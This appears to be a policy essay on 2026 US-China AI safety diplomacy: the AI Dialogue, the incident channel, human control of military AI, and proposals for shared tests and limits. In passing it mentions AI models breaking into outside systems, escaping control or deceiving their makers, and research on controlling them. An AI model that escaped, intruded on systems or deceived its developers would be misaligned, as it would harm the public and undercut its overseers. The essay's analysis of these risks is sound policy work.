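The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), doesn't mention AI, though it covers Iran, North Korea, 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, and announces boards for trade and investment. Bessent's interviews were therefore the main American evidence for the agreement. Two days after Guo spoke, Trump cancelled the signing of his own AI order to protect the American lead over China, which may help to explain why the White House hadn't publicized a dialogue with Beijing.

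### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended. It was the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, and AI had been added to the agenda.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries the Xinhua readout, has one sentence on AI, saying only that the two teams discussed it. Bessent told reporters that evening that the talks had been successful and that the two sides would meet again, but gave no further details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

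Soon afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). He also said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about them.

China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held their first AI dialogue in Geneva, outside that mechanism. The ministry added that it would stay in touch with the Americans through the same mechanism.

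The AI talks had thus moved from diplomats and technology officials to trade negotiators. This helps in that Bessent and He meet regularly and report to presidents who listen to them, so an agreement between them is likely to last at least a few months. But neither man writes AI rules, and the Chinese readout lists nobody from the CAC or MIIT. The move also makes it easier for either side to trade a promise on AI safety for a concession on soybeans, or to withdraw that promise in a dispute over tariffs.

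### Washington and the two new institutions

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. When he met Trump on the 24th, he proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and guard together against misuse of the technology. The White House then published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

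Unlike in May, both texts include AI, and they agree on almost everything. Each provides for an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits (Washington calls the technology "super intelligence") and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, a small difference that later became important. Both call it the "next" exchange, so the two governments apparently counted the New York session as the first.

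In the texts, the two governments promise very little about rules. An exchange of views commits neither side to compare its laws with the other's, write a common standard or publish what it hears. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make stability outlast the presidents' personal friendship.

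China wants the UN, rather than the AI Dialogue, to be the main channel for governing AI globally. Guo took this position on 28 September when a reporter asked whether the Dialogue would be a sufficient framework, and he added that China was willing to keep talking to the Americans, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva two years earlier.

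### Nobody has said who answers the phone

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. If a Chinese company lost control of a model that was spreading through American networks, a warning through the channel could save hours and stop Washington from mistaking an accident for an attack. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the red telephone of the Cold War, but that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it.

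In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The US could assign it to the Treasury, since Bessent negotiated it, or to the White House or a cybersecurity agency, and China could assign it to the CAC, the commerce ministry or the state security ministry. The choice matters because a trade official who gets an alert at night may not know what to do with it, while a security service may be tempted to use it as intelligence.

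By 5 December 2026, 71 days after the Washington summit ended, neither the United States nor China had announced that their AI channel was working. For comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum for the Cold War hotline on 20 June 1963, and the line was working by 30 August, also 71 days later. An annex to the memorandum specified the cable route and the teleprinters at each end.

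A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in Washington to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the Chinese text lists this separately from the AI channel and doesn't specify which line the governments would use if an incident involved a military AI system.

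### Did the AI Dialogue meet in November?

The negotiators left most of the details to the November session. A person familiar with the Chinese side's negotiations said time was very short in September, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a repost from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account expected the November session to cover specifics, such as how soon one country must tell the other about an escaped model.

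Bessent raised expectations further in a speech on 10 November. He said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report on the speech, also quotes his warning that the countries' approaches "will not always converge".

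There is no public evidence that the AI Dialogue then held a session of its own. The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen summit doesn't mention one, and Bessent didn't either in the parts of his interview that Reuters reported the day after the summit. On 24 November Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, without suggesting that it had taken place.

The simplest explanation is that the AI Dialogue session was delayed. If it had taken place and gone well, somebody would probably have said so. Another new body, the Board of Trade, which the two governments had agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week. Officials may still have met privately about AI, or Bessent may have counted conversations on the edge of the summit as the promised exchange.

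### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and much mutual praise, in the same week as new American restrictions on AI chips.

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a limit to military AI, under which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called the agreement very important and said competition between the two countries wouldn't affect it.

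He gave both a stronger and a weaker version of it, though. At one point he said humans should be involved in *any* military decision the technology makes, and at another only that it shouldn't act alone in *major* military actions. A ship's defence system that used AI to shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an officer would break the stronger version but probably not the weaker one.

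Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The readout does not mention military decisions, and it presents the line about human control as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the presidents. Xi had said much the same in July without any Americans present.

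The two accounts are compatible. Someone who believes that AI must always remain under human control presumably thinks this applies to warships too, and Bessent may have reported a real exchange that China preferred not to publish. China has been cautious about this subject before, declining in 2023 to sign an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Camp and Bachman suggest that it may have been reluctant to limit its military options.

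Still, the 2024 nuclear statement from Lima appeared in both governments' readouts, while this one appears in neither a joint text nor the Chinese summary. It is reasonable to believe Xi said something like this, but not to treat China as publicly committed to it. If Chinese officials repeated Bessent's wording or put it in the military memorandum, the agreement would deserve about as much weight as the Lima statement.

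### What is planned for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of the time. Reuters expects the presidents to address planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

Neither government has published an AI goal for Miami. The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which might include AI, but they haven't released a text. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thinks the two sides may start with something easy like farm trade, to show results and build trust. If they do, they may not get to AI for a while.

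The meeting will still be a good test of the AI Dialogue. Setting a date for the missed session, or naming the offices at each end of the incident channel, would show that officials had kept working. If the Miami readouts contain only another promise to discuss risks and benefits, the governments will have made little progress since May.

### The unofficial meetings

Scientists, scholars and former officials have talked more often than the governments. Diplomats call a meeting "Track 2" when nobody there represents a government, and "Track 1.5" when officials join. Camp and Bachman cite a Concordia AI count of eight such dialogues on AI between the two countries' experts from 2022 to the spring of 2024, only two of which were specifically about the safety of frontier models.

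The longest-running series brings together the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. Its participants have discussed AI and national security for more than five years and have published a glossary of AI terms in instalments. Two officials who use a term from the glossary can check there that they mean the same thing.

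The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly for scientists. Participants have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and have included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers.

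The red lines may have had some effect in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia used the term "red lines" in the framework that DeepSeek's policy refers to. The Beijing meeting is a plausible source, but safety researchers were already using the term widely before 2024. If the term did come from the meeting, scientists with no authority to negotiate have influenced a Chinese developer's policy more than either government's diplomats have.

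Camp and Bachman's *International AI safety dialogues*, an IAPS guide for organisers, concentrates on dialogues between people with technical backgrounds who don't represent their governments. They think there are too few of these dialogues, and that most unofficial meetings draw on foreign-policy and military circles instead. They note that nobody can enforce what unofficial meetings decide, but suggest that such meetings can fill in when official talks stop. This happened to some extent in July 2025, when Hinton, Yao and their colleagues met in Shanghai to discuss deceptive AI while the two governments had no AI talks.

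### Counting the results

This count includes only what the two governments agreed directly with each other, so it leaves out UN resolutions, the Bletchley Declaration and the unofficial meetings.

| Kind of result | Number | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements to talk | 4 | Government talks on AI safety (Woodside, 2023); an intergovernmental dialogue (Beijing, 2026); the AI Dialogue (Washington, 2026); the incident channel (Washington, 2026) |
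| Statements of principle | 2 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024); human involvement in major military operations (Shenzhen, 2026), on Bessent's word alone |
| Working mechanisms | 0 | No public sign that the AI Dialogue has met since its founding, or that the incident channel is in use |
| Changes in domestic rules | 0 | No American or Chinese AI rule that either government has attributed to the talks |

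In less than three years, the two governments have agreed three times to start roughly the same dialogue. Their fourth agreement to talk, the incident channel, is also only a plan for now, because nobody is known to staff it. If the AI Dialogue met privately in November, or if officials are already running the channel, there would be one or two working mechanisms instead of none.

The two governments have agreed on nothing about domestic AI rules, and of the gaps in their agreements, this one bears most directly on convergence. Six American companies signed the White House Accord four days after Xi left Washington, but the summit's AI provisions don't mention the accord. Both statements of principle are about armed forces, and neither would require OpenAI or DeepSeek to change how it tests or releases a model.

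## Kinds of convergence that talks could produce

Talks could make the United States and China more alike in several ways, some without changing any law. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. The characteristic can be the policy's objectives, its instruments (such as a compulsory safety test) or its settings (such as the pass mark). A claim that two countries are converging is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the characteristic and the period. American and Chinese AI laws could be converging even if they still differ greatly, as long as they differed more five years ago.

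The definition leaves out causes, but we need to know them to judge whether talks produced the convergence. Knill lists two causes that talks could bring about, which are communication between governments and, if the talks go very well, acceptance of a binding international rule. The others are independent invention, coercion and competition. Knill also reports an argument, disputed by other scholars, that a policy's instruments and their settings change more easily than the ideas behind it. If the argument is right, American and Chinese officials could agree on how to test a model's knowledge of pathogens long before they agreed on what a chatbot may say about politics.

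### Alike in one way and different in another

Two countries can have similar aims, legal texts, company practices or outcomes for the public. American and Chinese rules on AI companions show that countries can be alike in some of these ways but not others. California passed its companion law, SB 243, in October 2025. The CAC and four partner agencies issued China's final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

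The two countries' aims overlap. Governor Newsom warned that AI could exploit, mislead and endanger children, and the CAC gave similar reasons for its draft but added national security, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), China also treats emotional dependence as a harm in itself, at any age, while American state laws concentrate on suicide, self-harm and protecting children.

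California and China define companion chatbots similarly in law. California's definition covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). China's covers services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating while offering emotional companionship, in the translation quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The duties differ much more. China requires break reminders for all users, while California requires them only for users known to be minors. China also bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, and it requires providers to file a safety assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered users. California relies partly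 on lawsuits, in which a user can claim up to $1,000 per violation.

Companies in both countries now put users they identify as minors into a restricted mode. But China's two largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, also shut down the personas that users of all ages had built, some modelled on dead relatives. Adults in the United States can still use such personas.

Nobody knows yet whether the outcomes differ. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, whose privacy policy said only that it "may" verify their age. Many smaller Chinese apps also kept running. If lonely users moved to these apps, China could end up with about as many dependent people as before.

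Similar outcomes can also appear without similar laws. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) describes a Chinese-language test of well-known models against China's content rules. Models from the American Claude and GPT series met the compliance threshold, though no American law requires them to. Strict laws also don't guarantee that companies will be careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Mistral came last, despite the European Union's lead in AI safety regulation.

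Identical statutes would not guarantee that developers in both countries carry similar burdens, which is what matters for the worry about competition, or that dangerous models harm fewer people, which is what matters for safety.

Chinese and Western companies' AI safety practices have already converged somewhat without help from diplomats. In January 2025, when the American and Chinese governments had no AI talks under way, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) described the companies' safety promises as growing more alike. In September 2026, ten days before American and Chinese officials met in New York, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

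### Five forms, from an exchange to a treaty

Suppose both governments worry that a model could help someone make a pathogen. They could cooperate in any of five ways, each of which usually asks more of them than the one before:

1. **Exchange of information.** American officials explain how they discovered that a model could give such help, and Chinese officials describe what they have seen.
2. **Parallel action.** Each government makes its own developers test for the danger, for its own reasons, and tells the other what it is doing. Neither makes its tests depend on the other's.
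3. **Common technical standards and tests.** Both use the same tasks and scoring, so that a score of 60 means the same in Beijing as in Washington.
4. **Reciprocal limits.** Neither government lets its companies publish the weights of a model that scores above 60, on condition that the other government does likewise.
5. **A binding treaty.** The limit becomes a legal obligation, with procedures for inspections, disputes and withdrawal.

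| Form | What changes at home | Definitions needed | Verification needed | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | No rule has to change, but each government needs officials who can explain its methods and understand the other's | Enough shared vocabulary to follow the conversation | None | That the other side won't misuse what it hears |
| Parallel action | Each government adopts safety measures that it can later alter or drop | Agreement on which dangers they are discussing | None, though evidence that the measures exist helps | Confidence that the other side understands the danger |
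| Common standards and tests | Regulators or companies adopt the same methods and reporting formats | Exact tasks, test conditions and scoring | The ability to repeat a test, especially if one side accepts the other's results | Confidence in each other's laboratories |
| Reciprocal limits | Both countries hold back something they would otherwise do | A line clear enough to show when somebody crosses it | Evidence of compliance that arrives early enough to act on | Little if the checks are good, a great deal if they aren't |
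| Binding treaty | Domestic rules that bind companies and, in the United States, normally the consent of two-thirds of senators voting | Legal terms that survive changes in the technology | Agreed procedures for inspections and disputes | That the other side won't cheat or withdraw at a bad moment |

The order isn't strict, since a treaty that only obliged the two countries to report accidents would require less of them than an informal cap on training. With common tests, each country could run the shared test itself or, in a stronger version, accept the other's results, which makes sense only if it believes that the other's laboratories are competent and honest. Zhou Bowen, who heads both the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a new Chinese standards group on AI safety, has called for exploring the stronger version internationally, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

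*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue common goals independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested models jointly. Joint testing by the US and China would require someone to give a rival's experts access to a model.

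Even a simple exchange of information may be hard to staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has yet brought together diplomacy, national security authority and the ability to test models. The US Treasury, for example, can speak for the president but doesn't test models for knowledge of pathogens.

International rules would be a more demanding kind of convergence, and there is some Chinese interest in them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, that proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) surveys official Chinese statements on the subject. Such statements show that Beijing is willing to discuss international governance, but they are weak evidence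 that it would sign a treaty limiting its own developers. Supporting governance in general commits a government to very little.

### Proposals that leave the laws alone

In several of the best-known American arguments for talks, making the two countries' rules converge isn't a goal. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Under this approach, each country acts because it believes its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and makes the most important decisions internally rather than with the other. He wants talks to make both countries better at building AI safely and to give each a clearer idea of the other's precautions.

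Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and, for this purpose, unnecessary. The confidence he has in mind is in the other side's understanding of a danger, not in its intentions. Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they take a danger "very seriously", but a detailed conversation often reveals whether they have thought hard about it and worked on safeguards. Americans can combine that impression with their own analysis of China's interests to estimate what China will do.

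He also argues that the United States should not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because a government that adopts precautions as a reluctant concession won't carry them out well. If Chinese officials want only that bargain, he would have the United States leave the talks. He would welcome binding agreements but doesn't consider them necessary, and he concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

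*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, adopts Sheehan's idea and proposes an agenda. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to share their methods for assessing and reducing a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare testing protocols and ways of keeping models inside safe environments. The talks would exclude chip controls, pressure on China to restrict open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out negotiation and say the two governments shouldn't even aim for shared norms.

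The disappointing Geneva session of 2024 has been blamed partly on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. That may be too simple, since China's delegation also included people from its science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China. But sending people who understand the tests is still sound advice, especially now that trade negotiators lead the talks.

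Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, distinguishes dangers that one country can handle from those that threaten everyone. Chinese law can deal with a faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers people everywhere. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, concludes that the two countries should cooperate on these shared dangers without "shared rules or harmonized laws". They could begin by tracking incidents together and move on to joint red-team exercises, with strict protection for intellectual property. ITIF compares this with American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety.

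Castro doubts that national rules will converge, because countries never settled on one approach to gene editing or genetically modified crops. The record on crops supports him. China joined the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on moving living modified organisms across borders, but the United States didn't. His claim that his programme requires no trust is less convincing. Sharing a list of past failures may require none, but a company would need a good deal of trust to let a rival country's researchers attack its best model.

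These proposals don't call for matching laws, so by their standard the talks wouldn't be a failure if American and Chinese law stayed as different as they are now.

### The case for discussing a slower pace

Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which goes further and proposes that the two governments discuss how to slow AI development. The Center argues that research on controlling AI needs time above all, and that these discussions could create some. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter urging the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though the letter didn't specify a method.

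It proposed five results for September:

- a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control belongs in public
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control of AI

The governments agreed to the incident channel and set a month for another exchange, but they did not announce a definition, a declaration on research or a plan to discuss the pace of development.

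The Center argues from self-interest, including the Communist Party's wish to stay in power. Party leaders probably believe they can manage their own companies, so the Center reasons that they are more afraid of an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, but it is plausible given that American models broke into outside systems in July.

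The Center found some encouragement in a post by China's state broadcaster that was widely read as setting out Beijing's conditions. The broadcaster asked the two countries to distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. It also insisted that Washington first prove that its rules bind American companies. The Center thinks the United States has mostly met that condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires outside audits from 2028. Beijing could reasonably disagree, because by the Center's own account the federal framework for reviewing American models was secret, so Chinese officials couldn't have read it.

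### What Chinese scholars would accept

Researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai also expect modest results. Their *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that conditions for comprehensive cooperation are poor but that the two countries can still cooperate in specific areas. It recommends that they agree on safety baselines, particularly against terrorists and criminals, and gradually expand the list of points on which they agree.

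The Fudan researchers disagree with the Americans about chips. They call chip exports the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity in AI talks, while Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the talks. A Chinese official who shared the Fudan view could judge even a friendly exchange on testing methods by whether Washington had announced new export controls that week.

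Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, is more specific about what China could sign. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) proposes that the two countries exchange views on classifying risks, reporting incidents and red-teaming. She writes that China can support shared terms for risks and test formats that work in both countries, but that it can't accept one country's test results as an international standard, or safety evaluations that become a pretext for intrusive audits of weights, training data or core engineering. Her terms would therefore allow the weaker version of common tests, and might allow the stronger one if recognition were mutual. They would make it very difficult to check a limit on training by inspecting the model itself.

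In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University observes that the two governments have begun to agree that AI safety is important, even as they trust each other less. Xiao would start with cooperation against misuse by criminals and terrorists, including voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both governments consider unacceptable. Xiao also suggests protecting children as an easy way to show goodwill. The rules on AI companions are an obvious candidate for this, since both countries already have them and could compare results without giving away secrets.

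### Would parallel action change anything?

If each government does only what it already wanted to do, the talks may have added nothing. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model for future understandings, but it has this weakness. They explain that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement rather than the policy, so both countries would presumably have kept humans in charge without it. In Knill's terms, two independent responses to the same problem would have made their policies just as similar.

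Sheehan has two replies. First, a government may want to test for a danger but not know how, and exchanging methods improves the test. China could benefit from such an exchange, since it has no binding test for whether a model can help people develop biological weapons, and American researchers have worked on such tests for longer. Second, officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions assume there are none, and race harder. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Evidence that Chinese companies were delaying dangerous models would weaken that argument.

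The second reply depends on what the talks reveal, because mutual awareness calms a race only if what each side learns is reassuring. If American officials learned that a Chinese company was doing very little testing, they might want to race even harder. Chinese officials could at least describe DeepSeek's new risk policy and the staged release of GLM-5.3.

If American experts described a test for pathogen knowledge at one session, and TC260 published a test with the same unusual details a year later, that would be evidence that parallel action had worked and that the talks had helped. If both governments used each session only to list policies they already had, the talks would contribute nothing to convergence, but they would do little harm unless a government cited them as a reason not to regulate at home.

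### Can a safety method make a rival stronger?

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they make safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives three ways that sharing these methods can also pass on capabilities. Some methods already have more than one use. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it better behaved, but it works just as well for teaching it Communist Party ideology. Other methods can be repurposed. Developers can use a test of whether a model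 can carry out cyberattacks as a target for training one that can. Finally, research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies short of chips.

A good safety method can also encourage risk-taking. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster once he has better seatbelts and brakes. American officials refused to share nuclear control devices with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a Chinese military that could control its AI systems somewhat better might use them where it had not dared to before.

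One answer is that China's researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It proposes talking mainly about less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might gain from this because China has years of practice with compulsory reporting.

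Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by checking four areas of research against four risks: advancing AI capabilities everywhere, advancing a rival's in particular, exposing sensitive information, and giving a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They find that verification research and writing shared protocols are safer than sharing infrastructure or running joint evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. One danger of verification research is that a partner could hide a back door that lets it fake compliance later, but developers can reduce this risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

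Sheehan thinks that sharing approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities could be among the most valuable results of talks, but this is close to the area where Bucknall and colleagues see more risk. He suggests weighing each method's safety benefits against the capabilities it would add. If a method would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Where the details are too dangerous to share, officials could discuss the general approach instead. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, so experts would have to judge each case and would sometimes get it wrong.

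The Center for American Progress would publish research on alignment and control even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers build many of the world's open-weight models and Americans would be safer if those models were easier to control. This argument is persuasive for methods that mainly stop a model from escaping or deceiving its makers, but poor for a detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen, because criminals could read the test too.

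### Equal limits on unequal countries

Some people want the two governments to bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Any such deal has to account for American companies having far more computing power than Chinese ones.

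Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers could train a model with 10^28 operations next year and Chinese developers could manage 10^27. Washington would dislike a common cap of 10^27, because it would shrink the planned American training run by nine-tenths and leave the Chinese run unchanged. If each country instead agreed to halve its largest run, Beijing would object that the Americans kept their tenfold advantage and China had promised to stay behind.

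Naval arms control had the same problem a century ago. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's lower limit, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Export controls on chips make an AI version even harder. They already limit China's computing power, so Chinese negotiators would almost certainly ask why China should accept a second limit while the first remained. McGuire, like Sheehan, wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks. That is feasible in talks about incident reports, but much less so in talks about how much computing power each country may use.

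Limits on particular activities avoid some of this. Paul Triolo has suggested red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. A promise not to let AI agents attack hospitals would restrict both countries about equally, however many chips they had. But a limit on releasing open weights would fall mainly on China, because almost all its models are open, and a limit on using AI to automate AI research would probably fall harder on American companies, which have more computing power. The two governments could pair these limits so that each gave something up, although Sheehan's warning about half-hearted concessions would apply to both.

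The Center for American Progress' idea of defining a threat in advance suits the inequality better. The governments would agree now on which dangers justified slowing down, and neither would give up any computing power until one of those dangers appeared. The leading country would probably be the first to reach that point and have to slow down, but it would also have the dangerous model in its data centres.

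## Shared definitions

An alert system works only if both sides know what calls for an alert. When SARS began spreading in Guangdong in late 2002, international health rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they didn't oblige China to report it. Governments rewrote the rules in 2005. Health officials now ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours.

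The United States and China have nothing like this for AI. They agreed in September 2026 to set up the incident channel, but neither government has published a definition of an incident.

### When vague wording helps

Diplomats sometimes use vague words on purpose. In the communiqué that opened US-China diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognise". Each government could defend its own version at home, and the two countries have had embassies in each other's capitals ever since.

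The AI Dialogue benefits from similar vagueness. Its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to lead global governance of AI, so there might be no Dialogue if negotiators had insisted on a precise purpose.

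Vagueness does more harm in a term like "incident" than in a phrase like "exchanged views," because a duty officer may well have to decide in the middle of the night whether an event is an incident. A vague word then leads to delay or a wrong guess.

### Five disputed terms

Berkowitz reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents". Both governments presumably mean the same technology. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and an American lawyer who read the text that way could conclude that no "SI incident" had ever happened. A line in an annex stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this misreading.

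The two governments would find it harder to agree on which country a model belongs to. In EconoTimes' paraphrase, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the channel would let each government report a serious incident involving "its" models. If a criminal in a third country downloads DeepSeek's weights and attacks an American bank, Beijing could fairly say that the model was no longer China's once someone else was running it.

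The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots appear in English as both *Basic Security Requirements* and *Basic Safety Requirements*. In official use, the word also covers political stability. China's National Security Law of 2015 makes political security the foundation of national security, and political security means, above all, the Party's hold on power. This is why TC260's list of *anquan* risks begins with content that incites people to overthrow the state.

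The two countries' different understandings of "security" could affect the incident channel. Stan reports that before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. An American official would probably think of stolen model weights or a cyberattack. A Chinese official could include an American chatbot that helped people organise a protest. Listing particular events, such as an AI system breaking into a computer network, would be safer than relying on the word "security" in either language.

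"Human control" can mean that a person approves each action, that a person watches and can step in, or that AI in general never escapes human authority. Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control fits the broadest meaning, while Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement is about people taking part in particular military operations. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) pointed out that nuclear command in both countries still required human decisions but that some shipboard defences didn't. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that leaves much open to interpretation. In a 2018 paper for a United Nations arms conference, China listed being impossible to stop once started as one feature of the autonomous weapons that concerned it. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch wouldn't fit that description.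 Both governments could therefore sincerely endorse human control and still build such drones.

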